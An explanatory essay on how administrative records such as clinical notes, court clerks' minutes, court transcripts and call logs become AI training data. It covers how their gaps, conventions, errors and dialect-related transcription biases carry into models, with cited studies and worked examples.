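# Administrative Records as AI Training Data: Errors, Omissions, Bias and Remedies

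## What administrative records are and how they become training data

An administrative record is text or data that staff write to run their institution's work. Hospitals, courts, police forces, benefit offices and call centres produce such records constantly. For example, a night nurse has to know what the day nurse gave a patient, an insurer wants grounds for a payment, and an appeal court needs a witness's exact words. Few of the people who write these records have computer models in mind, but developers of artificial intelligence (AI) value them because they are plentiful and somebody else has already paid for the writing.

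Secondary use means using a record for a purpose its writers did not have. Medical research is an old secondary use, and training AI is a newer one. The source event is what happened or what people said, as distinct from what somebody wrote down. If a patient falls on a ward, the fall is the source event and the line "found on floor, 3 a.m." is a record of it. Anyone who builds a model from hospital files has only such records to work from.

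A model here is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software runs the program on many examples, compares each output with the desired one, called the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to narrow the gap. To build a model that predicts heart failure, for example, a developer needs the files of past patients and a yes-or-no label for whether each patient developed it.

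### Who writes the records, and under what pressure

Doctors and nurses write clinical notes during or after a visit, mainly to remind themselves and inform colleagues. The clinician or a specialist coder also assigns a billing code, a short standard symbol for the diagnosis or treatment, which an insurer or public payer uses to work out the fee. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) lists the pressures on the person writing. Shortage of time makes for poorer notes. Where payment depends on the diagnosis, doctors have a reason to pick one that pays. Fear of lawsuits also affects what they record, more in the United States than in Europe. Doctors who know that others will read the file may leave out an uncertain diagnosis, and may be slower to write down depression than diabetes. The list is based on the group's long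 experience with such data, not on measurement, and the paper describes the size and direction of most of these effects as unknown.

A court transcript is a word-for-word account of a hearing. A court reporter types it on a shorthand machine, or a transcriber works from a recording. Its most important readers are lawyers and appeal judges. The reporter must keep up with people who mumble, talk fast and interrupt one another. The transcript records little besides words, so a nod or a long silence does not appear unless someone in the room remarks on it.

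A clerk's minute of the same hearing may record in a few lines that bond was set, a public defender was appointed, and the next date was scheduled. The clerk types it so that court staff know where the case stands. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) worked with thousands of such minutes from one American city and found that clerks enter them by hand at the time of each proceeding, using local abbreviations and set phrases.

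Call logs are written in more of a hurry than other administrative records. An emergency call-taker fills one in while the caller is still talking, entering a time, an address, an incident type from a fixed list and some free text. Dispatchers and crews use the log to know where to go and what to expect, but the call-taker knows only what a frightened person has managed to say. Less is at stake at a company's service desk, but the agent who picks a "reason for call" from a menu often has another customer waiting.

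### From event to model

Verheij and colleagues described the route from a medical visit to a reused dataset as similar to a food chain, in which contamination at one link affects every later link. Their chain ends in a researcher's analysis. If model training replaces that analysis, the chain has seven links: event, capture, coding, storage, extraction, cleaning and training.

Payment rules can affect which events take place, and so which ones are recorded. A British payment scheme encouraged family doctors to take blood pressure readings across the whole population, while the Dutch scheme covered only patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes. British files therefore hold readings for almost everyone, and Dutch files hold complete readings only for the chronically ill. An average over the pooled files would be invalid, even though no doctor made a mistake.

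At capture, someone describes the event in words or figures, and later users of the file cannot see whatever that person leaves out. Coding then replaces the description with an entry from a fixed list. The International Classification of Primary Care, a list for family doctors, has only about 600 codes for diagnoses and symptoms, so different complaints share a code. Longer lists are harder to use, and doctors may apply them inconsistently.

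Stored records carry a time stamp, which often shows when the entry was typed. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models called Comet on hospital and clinic records held by Epic, an American maker of medical-records software. They generally ordered events by when staff documented them. Pain that began at midnight and was recorded at eight in the morning would count as an eight o'clock event.

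Extraction means copying the data out of the system where staff use them. For medical records, the software vendor usually writes the extraction program. Verheij and colleagues pointed out that vendors often keep its workings secret, so later users can judge it only by its output. Patients may also refuse to share their data. Access to court records varies by county. *Governance Conflicts and Public Court Records* (Abrams and Sanfilippo, 2023) compares access rules in Illinois and California. Champaign County, Illinois, gives the public no access to adoption, juvenile delinquency or sexual assault cases, among others. In California's Alpine County, with 1,204 residents, outsiders have to request records from the court. A model trained on "public court records" therefore learns from whatever each county releases.

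Cleaning removes what the developer regards as noise. Waxler and colleagues started from Cosmos, Epic's pool of de-identified records, which then covered more than 300 million patients at 310 health systems. They kept the 118 million who were between 18 and 120 years old on 1 January 2012 and had at least two successive face-to-face visits within a two-year period between that date and April 2025. The visit rule is meant to exclude people who get their main care elsewhere, but it must also exclude many who seldom see a doctor. Read literally, the age rule excludes everyone born after 1 January 1994, some of whom were 31 by the time the data end.

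Scanned legal text needs a different kind of cleaning. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes how court opinions from CourtListener, a free archive run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, were cleaned by correcting errors that software had made in reading scanned pages and deleting repeated characters and boilerplate (stock wording). A program that corrects a misread word is guessing, and its guess goes into the training text unmarked.

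In the last step, training, software converts the data once more, into tokens, the units on which a model operates. Comet's vocabulary has 7,105 tokens. The software sorts each laboratory value into one of ten bands, so a patient whose reading worsens within a band shows no change. The training data do not include doctors' written notes in any form. Waxler and colleagues acknowledged both limits, along with errors in the underlying documentation and gaps where patients had received care outside the 310 systems.

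### Three roles for a record

Administrative records can serve as text for a model to learn from. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, train by repeatedly predicting the next token of a document. This requires no handwritten labels, because the document itself contains the next token. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) assembled more than 132 million documents for such training, mostly from government sources. The collection includes federal court filings and dockets (a court's running lists of the events in each case). Comet trains the same way on medical events instead of words. Given a patient's history up to some point, it predicts the next diagnosis, drug order or test result.

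A record can also be the input to a prediction. To predict whether a patient will return within a month, a hospital gives the model that patient's file, and the prediction depends on what the file contains.

A record can also supply the label. US federal courts assign each civil case a "nature of suit" code, a number for the type of dispute. Bommarito and colleagues turned these codes into a classification task in which the model must produce the code in the court's records.

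One project can use records in all three ways. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) first trained a model to write clinical narratives, such as the brief summary of a hospital stay, from the raw timeline of a patient's measurements and treatments, then trained it further to predict heart failure, type 2 diabetes and readmission within 30 days. The timeline is input, the doctors' prose is text to learn from, and evidence of a later diagnosis or readmission provides the label.

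The effect of an error depends on how the record is used. Suppose a doctor enters the code for the wrong disease. In training text, one wrong code among billions of events will hardly matter, but if many doctors habitually make the same mistake, the model will learn to reproduce it. As input, the code can make the prediction for that patient wrong. As a label, it teaches the model a wrong answer. Developers usually test a model on labels from the same source, so the test may then count a correct prediction as a failure.

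### A worked case: clerks' minutes from one city

Rosen and Culotta built a model to predict what will happen at the next hearing of a criminal case from what has happened so far. They intended it for researchers and watchdogs who study courts, and warned against using it to decide bail, charges, pleas or sentences. Their dataset has 2,533 cases with 19,459 proceedings. For each proceeding, the model predicts which of 20 outcomes occurred, such as "bond set", "charges refused" or "pled guilty to charges".

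Information is first lost when records are entered. Some clerks typed the wrong case number, so proceedings appear under the wrong case. Rosen and Culotta found such errors but had no independent source for counting them, so the share of misfiled minutes in the training data is unknown.

Rosen and Culotta extracted the 20 outcomes from the text of the court's minutes because the files had no ready-made fields for them. They used regular expressions, which are text-matching rules. If a minute contains a certain pattern of words, the software marks the matching outcome as having occurred. It records that the event did not happen when the clerk used a phrase that no rule covers. The rules yielded 31,791 labels, ranging from 5,424 for a postponement to 401 for a sentence without jail time. A hand check of 100 entries found no wrong labels, but Rosen and Culotta could not tell how many outcomes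 the rules had missed.

A correct label can omit the reason for a court's decision. In one domestic violence case, the model gave a probability of .995 to a stay-away order, which forbids a defendant to approach the protected person. The label correctly showed no such order, but the clerk's minute recorded that the court "could not issue a domestic stay away order" because nobody had supplied information about the victim. The label would have been the same if the judge had seen no need for an order.

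The court's system stores one original bond amount and one total for each case, and the total reflects changes over the life of the case. Rosen and Culotta attached both figures to each proceeding after the starting point, so a forecast made early in a case can use an amount that a judge set months later. The harm is probably small, because they found that bond amounts contributed little to the predictions.

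The cleaned data include only cases with a single defendant, complete demographic details and at least one outcome that the rules could find, and they exclude extraditions. The final dataset contains every remaining case with a rare outcome and a random selection of the others. This sampling helps the model learn rare events, but it also makes them more common in the dataset than in the courts, so the dataset should not be used to estimate the city's conviction or jailing rates.

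For training, an existing language model called BERT converted each minute into a list of 768 numbers. BERT handles at most 512 tokens, so the software cut off the rest of any longer minute. A second model, a transformer (the design also used in chatbots), combined these numbers with charges, demographics, bond, earlier outcomes and dates to make the forecast.

The minutes of each hearing are used as both labels and input. Those from a March hearing supply the labels the model should have predicted from earlier hearings, and then become input for predicting the April hearing. If the clerks never record something, it is missing from both the input and the labels, so the omission does not lower the model's score.

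That score was .57 on a scale from 0 to 1, against .18 for random guesses weighted by how common each outcome is. Rosen and Culotta had the software pick exactly as many outcomes as had occurred at each hearing, so .57 means that 57% of the picks were right. Without that information, the score fell to between .52 and .53. A simpler type of model did about as well, at .59. First appearance hearings were almost perfectly predictable (.99), and the acceptance of charges almost not at all (.13). When Rosen and Culotta withheld the text that clerks type by hand and in haste, the score dropped from .57 to .53, the largest loss from removing any single type of input they tested.

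### Where developers use such records now

Epic has renamed its Comet models Curiosity. Its page *Comet a New Medical Intelligence for Clinical and Operational Insights* lists planned uses, including forecasts of long hospital stays, readmission within 30 days and new conditions such as pancreatic cancer. Epic offered the models to researchers at participating organisations from February 2026, and it promises a separate evaluation of each use before the forecasts enter daily care. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026) names the training source as Cosmos, which holds records of more than 300 million patients. Only the technical paper's description of its filters shows that well under half of those patients contributed to the 2025 models.

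Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns the legal database Westlaw, announced a large language model called Thomson in August. The company further trained an existing open-source model on material from Westlaw, its legal and tax guidance services and Reuters news, and has used less than 10% of its content so far. Much of this material is not an administrative record in the strict sense, because judges write opinions and editors write guidance for outside readers. The contracts that Thomson Reuters' *Meet Thomson* lists next to case law are closer to working papers.

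Firms that sell call-centre software also train models on recorded calls, for example to summarise conversations. This adds a step, because speech-recognition software usually turns the recording into text first and gets some words wrong. Whether a vendor may train on its clients' calls or files depends largely on contract and privacy law. Thomson Reuters states that it does not train Thomson on customer data. Public court records have fewer such barriers. Abrams and Sanfilippo found relatively little oversight in either Illinois or California of what people do with those records after obtaining them.

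## Why a record that serves its own readers can mislead others

Contracts and access rules settle whether a developer may train on a set of records, but the records may still be wrong for the job. Sociologists and specialists in medical computing have argued since the 1960s that a record can mislead anyone who reads it for a purpose other than the writer's. Put together from their work, the argument runs like this:

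1. Staff write records for readers who share their situation.
2. Those readers supply whatever the writer left unsaid.
3. A new user, human or machine, does not share the situation.
4. The record therefore misleads the new user.

The classic studies concern medicine, though court clerks who write in local abbreviations leave outsiders with much the same problem.

### The clinic folders in Los Angeles

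*„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel 2000), the German edition of a 1967 chapter, describes several years of research at a psychiatric outpatient clinic of the University of California, Los Angeles. Garfinkel, an American sociologist, wanted to know how the clinic chose its patients. His team planned to follow a group of applicants through intake, examination and treatment and count how many were lost at each stage. Because the clinic readily shared its folders, the team expected that closely supervised coders could copy out the facts. After a trial, the team decided that the work needed sociology graduates and let them infer what the folders did not state.

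Even so, the coders could not find all the information they wanted. Of 661 cases, almost all recorded the patient's sex and 91% the age, but education was missing from 61% and occupation from 56%. The folders nearly always (99.7%) showed which clinician had taken part in the intake interview. The coders could find no reason for about a fifth of the cases in which the clinic had turned an applicant away. The team dropped other items for lack of information, including income, missed appointments and the type of treatment staff had recommended.

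Garfinkel regarded the gaps as normal, in the sense that staff produced them by following the clinic's accepted rules for doing the work properly, not through carelessness. Time was part of the reason. A clinician can learn a patient's age and sex almost at a glance, but a work history takes up interview time. Garfinkel doubted that money for more record-keepers would solve the problem, because forms create problems of their own. Clinicians who know a case well may find that neither "yes" nor "no" is a fair answer to a printed question. Choosing one to be helpful and obey the form distorts the case, while clinicians who write a note in the margin will soon need notes on many items in many cases. When the clinic changes its procedures, a term on the form can also change its meaning while the printed wording stays the same.

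Garfinkel's main explanation was that clinicians kept the folders so that staff would have material for an answer if someone later asked whether clinic and patient had dealt with each other as they should. He called this the contractual use of a folder. The contract he had in mind was the accepted understanding of what a clinic owes its patients, not a signed agreement.

He contrasted it with actuarial use, in which the reader treats the file as a source of statistics. His example was a record of instalment payments, where standard terms and rules fix what every entry means, so a stranger who knows the rules can read it as well as the people involved. When his team read the clinic folders as actuarial records, they could not see why staff kept such poor records so diligently. The diligence made sense once the team read the folders as material for a possible contract. The pattern of gaps fits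 this explanation, since staff recorded who had handled a case much more reliably than they recorded the patient's schooling. However, the effort of asking would explain much of the same pattern, and the table cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Staff also write for strangers

Staff write for other readers as well as their colleagues. *When data drive health* (Koopman, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a history of the medical record, found that clinics often collect particular data because insurers require them. Anthropology News reports that American software companies built the "problem list", a list of a patient's current diagnoses, primarily for billing. Dutch doctors who look after elderly patients described similar pressures in interviews for *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians* (2024). Many record things in case of a complaint ("You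 do write down a lot just in case," one said), and those in rehabilitation log the time they spend on each patient to secure funding.

Garfinkel's contractual reader may also come from outside the clinic. Staff write for such readers as well as for colleagues, and both have set questions. A developer usually wants to know something different, namely what was wrong with the patient and what happened next.

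Writing for strangers can even make a record more misleading, because it encourages a tidy account. *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (Berg and Bowker, 1996) draws partly on the months Marc Berg spent on hospital wards. When a patient has been in hospital for several days, nurses may skip a blood pressure reading and copy the previous day's figure. Junior doctors often ask a nurse what to prescribe, then fill in the order form as if the decision had been theirs. Berg and Bowker did not regard this as lying. These small adjustments keep the work moving, and together they produce a file in which a sign leads to a diagnosis, the diagnosis to a therapy and the therapy to an outcome. An insurer can use that file, but a model trained on it would underestimate how much blood pressure varies and how much say nurses have in prescriptions.

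Routine checks may not catch a copied reading, because it still leaves the file complete. In *Records as Phenomena*, a sociology thesis on hospital records, Raffel observed that administrators were concerned with whether files were complete rather than whether they were accurate.

Record-keeping also changes the events it records. The temperature chart that Berg and Bowker examined divides each day into eight-hour periods, so nurses take a reading in each one, and the patient's sleep has to fit around the readings. Doctors then treat the peaks they see on the chart. A model trained on such charts will learn the ward's timetable along with the course of the illness.

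### What colleagues fill in

Garfinkel compared the entries in a folder to remarks in a conversation among people who already know what the talk might be about. To understand them, a reader has to know or assume something about who typically writes such entries, on what occasions, and how staff and patients usually deal with each other.

Berg and Bowker gave an example from a cancer ward. One day's note on a patient they call Mr Wood begins "Now 8 days post-reinfusion", names two antibiotics with their doses, and adds "Origin?" Colleagues know that doctors had returned the patient's own bone marrow cells eight days earlier, and that the question is about the cause of a fever. Intensive care staff measure a patient's fluid balance to the millilitre, but they know the total is approximate because they then add a rough allowance for sweat that is far larger than a millilitre. A stranger reading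 the record would take the total as exact.

Colleagues do not always fill the gaps correctly, though. *Three controversies in health data science* (Peek and Rodrigues, 2018) cites research on family doctors using electronic records, some of whom updated the problem list at 5% of visits and others at 60%. A colleague who did not know the writer's habits could mistake an old list for a current one. Garfinkel found that clinicians and administrators often knew the faults of their records as well as researchers did, and worried about them as much. He added that staff who search the folders for research run into the same trouble as outsiders. Insiders have much less of an advantage when they read a file for statistics than when they read it to do the clinic's own work.

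### New users who know the background

Whether a new user lacks the context depends partly on what "context" means. *Lost in digitalization* (2026), a paper on the future of medicine, separates three senses: the patient's personal circumstances, the conditions under which the data were obtained, and the medical data that were left out. The paper warns that once an omission is no longer visible, later readers may no longer know that anything is missing.

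A new user can have some of this knowledge. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records*, a 2023 review for people who want to analyse British doctors' files, advises that experience of creating such records helps in interpreting them. A former ward nurse who joins a development team would know about copied blood pressures, but she would not know from that experience what software did to the files afterwards.

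Eight Dutch general practices supply their patient files to two research databases. *Implications of Data Extraction and Processing of Electronic Health Records* (van Essen, Twickler and colleagues, 2025) used this overlap to isolate the effect of software by comparing 41,857 patients who appeared in both databases for 2019. The doctors kept one file per patient, so the differences between the databases had to arise after the doctors had written the files.

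| Average per patient, 2019 | Academic GP registry | Nivel database |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultations and home visits | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| All contacts | 8.58 | 7.40 |
| Prescriptions | 6.75 | 5.90 |
| Episodes of illness | 1.61 | 3.74 |

For consultations and visits, the researchers selected the same five insurance claim codes in both databases, and the remaining gap was well within what chance could produce. For episodes of illness, the two databases used different definitions. The academic registry takes episodes as doctors entered them. Nivel, a Dutch health research institute, runs three years of data through a program that sets its own end dates, carries illnesses over from the previous year and absorbs a symptom such as a cough into a longer-running diagnosis such as asthma. If a developer trained a model to predict the number of episodes, the typical correct answer in one database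 would be more than double that in the other.

One database identified patients by part of the postcode, year of birth and sex, so van Essen and colleagues may have matched some people wrongly, but such errors could hardly produce a gap of this size in the averages. The gap also varied by disease. Among all patients of the eight practices, the two databases gave almost the same rate of diabetes (64.2 and 64.7 cases per 1,000 patient-years), but 51.8 against 63.1 for cough. Even the cough difference fell just short of the researchers' threshold for significance, which scales a gap by the spread of the data, though a health planner would probably still care about a rate 22% higher. Although some of the researchers work at Nivel, the team lacked a detailed account of the processing steps.

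### How badly does the record mislead?

Some evidence suggests that routine records are good enough to reuse. Van Essen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found them accurate for identifying symptoms and diseases, and that suggested researchers need not verify them first. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011), a study of pneumonia, provides evidence both for and against this view.

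In 1997 a research group led by Fine sorted pneumonia patients into five classes of severity and reported the death rate in each. The group used the traditional method, in which an expert reads and interprets every patient's file. Hripcsak's group tried to reproduce the result with a program that searched the database of New York-Presbyterian Hospital. The program looked for signs of pneumonia, such as a diagnosis code or a mention in a discharge summary, and then required supporting X-ray evidence and at least one symptom. Excluding patients who had probably caught the disease in hospital left 18,715 cases from 1996 to 1999.

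The death rates roughly followed Fine's, and a manual review showed that the program had classified most cases correctly. But Fine's figure was outside the margin of error in every class. Patients in the healthiest class died at almost twice the rate of those in the class rated one step sicker.

The review found two main causes. Many patients did not have pneumonia at all, and some of these had suffered a cardiac arrest or received a heart transplant. Others were far sicker than their files suggested. When someone with severe pneumonia died in the emergency department, the team had spent little time recording symptoms, so to the program the file described an apparently healthy patient who had died. A doctor from that department would have understood the sparse file at once. Such deaths were few, but they fell in a class where hardly anyone should die, so they raised its death rate substantially.

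Hripcsak and colleagues then also required a formal diagnosis code for pneumonia and, for hospital inpatients, a discharge summary. Very short stays did not need a summary, so requiring one removed people who died on arrival. This left 1,935 cases, about a tenth of the earlier number, and their death rates no longer differed statistically from Fine's. In the sickest class the rate was now somewhat below Fine's, possibly because the new rule had removed some of the worst cases. The researchers acknowledged that without Fine's figures they would have had trouble telling whether to trust their own. Fine had studied different patients, so the match shows that the New York death rates are plausible but not that the program placed each patient correctly.

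### Forbidding reuse, or paying for it

One conclusion is that nobody should reuse records at all. The Dutch informatics researcher Johan van der Lei stated this as a law in his 1991 editorial *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records*: "data shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected". According to Peek and Rodrigues, his reason was that people easily misinterpret health data outside the context in which staff collected them.

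That reason supports a narrower rule than the one he stated, because records can be used for a new purpose by people who still understand their context. As Scott et al. (2017) point out, few people would object if a health service used its records to trace a batch of antigen, audit the quality of care or answer a complaint, even though nobody foresaw these uses when the records were written. Privacy law may still limit such uses, but van der Lei's worry about misreading hardly applies when the people using the records know how their colleagues made them.

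The law would also rule out research that is hard to do any other way. Peek and Rodrigues describe a study that linked the records of 10.9 million Australians and found 24% more cancer among people who had had a CT scan, which uses a relatively high dose of X-rays. They also cite an analysis of births in England, which estimated that a ban on smoking in public places prevented 991 stillbirths and 430 newborn deaths in four years. Both results are open to doubt because nobody assigned scans or smoking bans at random. Some doctors may have ordered scans because of symptoms from a cancer that nobody had yet found, and care of newborns was probably improving anyway. Understanding the records perfectly would not remove these doubts. But the Australian researchers did use their knowledge of why doctors order scans, by excluding everyone who received a cancer diagnosis within a year of the scan.

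The weak conclusion is that reuse is possible but takes this sort of work, which somebody must do. Berg and Goorman (1999), in *The contextual nature of medical information*, argued that connecting the right computers is not enough, because information is always entangled with the setting in which people produced it. Others can disentangle it, but the more varied the settings in which it has to be usable, the more work that takes. They called this the "law of medical information". The law doesn't specify how much work is needed, and the amount clearly varies. Van Essen and colleagues made consultations comparable by agreeing on five codes, while Hripcsak and colleagues needed a manual review and an outside reference, and had to give up nine cases in ten.

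Berg and Goorman then asked who has to do the work and who benefits. These are often different people. Clinicians could explain an entry most easily when writing it, but the Dutch doctors in the 2024 interviews ranked reuse low among their reasons for recording, and most were mainly concerned with patient care. In *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025), clinicians, data scientists and health officials in South Carolina all described difficulties with the records, so no one group could have fixed the problems alone.

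Asking staff to write for distant readers does not necessarily solve this, because the request affects what they write. Berg and Bowker followed American nurses who were building a standard list of nursing tasks for hospital computers. One of the project's leaders thought the usual measures of productivity were wrong for nursing, since nurses who spend longer with patients may be teaching them how to avoid a relapse. The project soon began assigning times to tasks anyway, because hospital accounting required them. One presentation added up 63 minutes of tasks for each of 620 new patients a year to justify three-tenths of a nursing post. Figures like these circulate easily, although the people who supply them may not believe them.

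### Could a model learn the missing context?

Training on a very large number of records might supply some of the background more cheaply than people can. Most of what Garfinkel thought a reader must know concerns the typical writer, the typical occasion and the usual course of events, and training picks up such regularities. A model trained on enough oncology notes may well treat "Origin?" after a list of antibiotics as a question about a fever.

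Records also contain indirect evidence of facts that nobody entered. Peek and Rodrigues describe a Dutch study of rehabilitation that used insurance data on 35,919 heart patients. The data included no measure of how well the heart was working, so the researchers used other entries instead, such as prescriptions for digitalis, a drug that doctors typically give when the heart is weak. They estimated that rehabilitation cut deaths by 35%, much more than trials usually find. That could be because trials enrol healthier patients, or because the substitute entries missed part of the difference between patients who did and did not receive rehabilitation. Peek and Rodrigues note that no analytical method can correct for something that nobody measured.

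A larger model has the same limit. A copied blood pressure reading looks the same as a new reading that happened not to change. Software might detect that some wards report too many identical readings, but it could not identify which ones the nurses had copied. Likewise, a model could learn which doctors neglect the problem list only if its data showed who had written each entry. It also cannot ask the writer about a puzzling entry, as a colleague can.

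As with the court clerks' omissions, a copied figure would not lower a model's score on further records from the same source. Cases in which somebody has independently established what happened would better show whether the model had learned the context. The emergency deaths in New York suggest one such test. Evaluators could collect nearly empty files from two groups of patients, those who were too ill for anyone to stop and write and those who had little wrong with them, and ask the model how sick each person was. They would have to cut off each file before the outcome, because a recorded death would reveal the answer. If files from the two groups contained the same entries, no reader could tell them apart, and the best answer would be to say that the record leaves it uncertain.

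Another check is possible when a clinic changes its procedures but keeps the same printed terms on its forms. A model that relies on the old meaning should get worse from that date, while clinic staff would adjust. The two Dutch databases allow a third check without new data collection. Evaluators could give a model both databases' records of the same patient's year and compare the forecasts. Since the patient is the same, widely different forecasts would mean the model was responding to the databases' conventions.

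## Errors in what the record says

Knowing a database's conventions does not help when an entry is wrong. An error here means a mismatch between a record and the event it describes. Proving an error requires independent evidence of the event, which institutions often do not keep. Some of the firmest measurements of error therefore come from written records of speech, because researchers can compare them with recordings.

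### Random and systematic error

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict diabetes and uses the diagnoses in patients' files as labels. Staff sometimes miss a true case and sometimes record a case that does not exist. Let m be the share of true cases they miss, and f the share of healthy patients they wrongly mark as diabetic. Now take patients whose true probability of having diabetes is p. Those who have it contribute (1 − m)p to the recorded cases, and those who do not contribute f(1 − p). The sum is the probability that a file shows diabetes:

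recorded probability = f + (1 − m − f)p

A model that fits its training data well will output this figure instead of p.

Error is random when m and f are the same for all cases, and systematic when they depend on who or what staff are recording. Under random error, the recorded probability still rises with p, provided that m and f add up to less than 1. A clinic that calls in its hundred highest-scoring patients will therefore call the same people as it would with perfect records. Random error matters more if the clinic uses a fixed cut-off. If staff miss 40% of all cases and add no false ones, a patient needs a true probability of one in three to reach a cut-off of 0.20.

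Systematic error can also rank patients in the wrong order of risk. Suppose p is 0.30 in two groups, and staff add no false cases but miss 10% of the true cases in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded probabilities are then 0.27 and 0.18. If the model's inputs allow it to distinguish the groups, a program that offers a test to everyone with a predicted probability above 0.20 will include the first group and exclude the second, although both face the same risk. Even a second-group patient with a true probability of 0.40 will score 0.24, below the 0.27 of a first-group patient whose true probability is 0.30. Removing group membership from the inputs may not help, because a postcode or preferred language often reveals it.

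False additions are most harmful when a condition is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, and staff miss a tenth of them and wrongly mark 1% of everyone else, about 1.9% of files show the disease, and more than half of those files are wrong.

Testing the model on more files from the same source does not reveal any of this. Anyone who has measured m and f can solve the formula for p, but only if these rates are constant within each group. In practice, they may vary with the ward, the hour or how ill the patient is.

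### Court reporters in Philadelphia

Court transcripts should be among the most accurate records, because a court reporter's main job is to record speech accurately. American court reporters must transcribe 95% or 98% of words correctly to be certified, depending on the certifying body, but the tests don't measure their accuracy on nonstandard dialects. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested Philadelphia court reporters on African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

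Jones and Kalbfeld described the design in a blog post with the same title. Nine native speakers from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences that the researchers had taken from real speech. The sentences covered 13 features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is". Twenty-seven reporters took part, a third of the official pool in the city's courts. For each sentence, they heard a warning tone, the sentence twice, and ten seconds of silence, in which they wrote it down and paraphrased it in "classroom English". The reporters said the sound was better than in court.

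On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the full sentences right, and none reached 95%. In 31% of the sentences, their errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where. One reporter turned "He don't eat meat" into "He's bindling me", and another turned "He a delivery man" into "he's Larry, man". The reporters paraphrased only about a third of the sentences correctly, although the post's introduction gives a failure rate of 77%, which does not match. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

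By the definition above, these errors are systematic only if the same reporters do better with other speakers. They probably do, but the study compared their accuracy with the certification standard, which reporters meet mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. The gap of 12 percentage points therefore combines the effect of dialect with other differences between the tests, such as the use of isolated sentences without context. Ordinary testimony probably also has fewer dialect features than the test sentences, which the researchers chose for those features, but a reporter in court usually hears a sentence only once and in worse conditions.

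If the gap does carry over to trials, transcripts used to train a language model will contain more nonsense and more wrong facts in these witnesses' answers than in the lawyers' questions. The model cannot recover what a witness said from the transcript.

### What speech-recognition software gets wrong

Health services, probation offices and police forces increasingly use software to transcribe speech. Developers usually judge it by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The best systems now average about 4.4% on a public leaderboard. The measure treats all words alike, so transcribing "I was at home" as "I was not at home" counts as one error.

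*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined how transcription errors affected meaning. CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, transcribed about 65 minutes of conversation by 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, each with his own microphone in a quiet room. The researchers counted 1,341 errors, affecting around 10% of the transcripts. Wrong words made up 59% of the errors, missing words 37% and added words 4%. The software once skipped eleven seconds of speech. It also supplied words in 57 of the 69 places where the researchers could not make out what the speaker had said.

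By the researchers' own judgement, 88.5% of the wrong words and phrases changed the meaning. Many made no sense, so a reader might notice them. But 26.5% changed the meaning while fitting the sentence and sounding like the original, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". There were roughly three such errors per minute of speech.

People who check the transcripts catch only some of these errors. The researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting the software's output, and although they were trained in phonetics, they missed several errors in the first rounds. They suspect that reading the software's version affects what a listener hears. In a pilot study by Harrington and a colleague, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns.

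All 13 men had regional accents, so this study cannot compare them with speakers of standard English. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine freely available speech recognition systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans who had all read the same set of prompts, which rules out differences in vocabulary. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine. The most accurate system got 8.45% of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.79% of white speakers' words. On Whisper's large version the rates were 10.25% and 9.42%, a gap that chance could explain. A hospital that switched from Whisper to the better system would have lower error rates for both groups, but the rate for Black speakers would be about three times the rate for white speakers. The switch would clearly help someone reading a single transcript, but a model that used the transcripts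 to compare people's risk could rank them less fairly.

Commercial products show gaps too. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives word error rates for four of them on recordings from the Pacific Northwest:

| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian American | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
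| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The choice of product matters at least as much as the speaker's group. Amazon's system made fewer errors with every group than Apple's made with the group it handled best.

Transcription errors affect both m and f, although the word error rate measures neither directly. A model that looks for symptoms in the transcript will miss a case if the software transcribes a patient's mention of chest pain as something else, and will record a false one if the software inserts a symptom the patient never mentioned.

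Whisper is known to invent text. The program predicts words partly from the sound and partly from which words usually follow one another, so when the sound contains little information, it tends to write a likely sentence anyway. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), one large version wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of background room noise. The paper also summarises a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 clips from a collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. The error is systematic, because inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

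Accent can have a similar effect. Ginjala and colleagues found that the same large version added 9.62 words for every 100 spoken with an Indian accent, compared with 0.96 for an American accent. Most of the additions were repetition loops or small grammatical words, and about 9% changed the meaning. Five newer systems that use a separately trained language model each added fewer than 3.1 words per 100 on the Indian-accented recordings.

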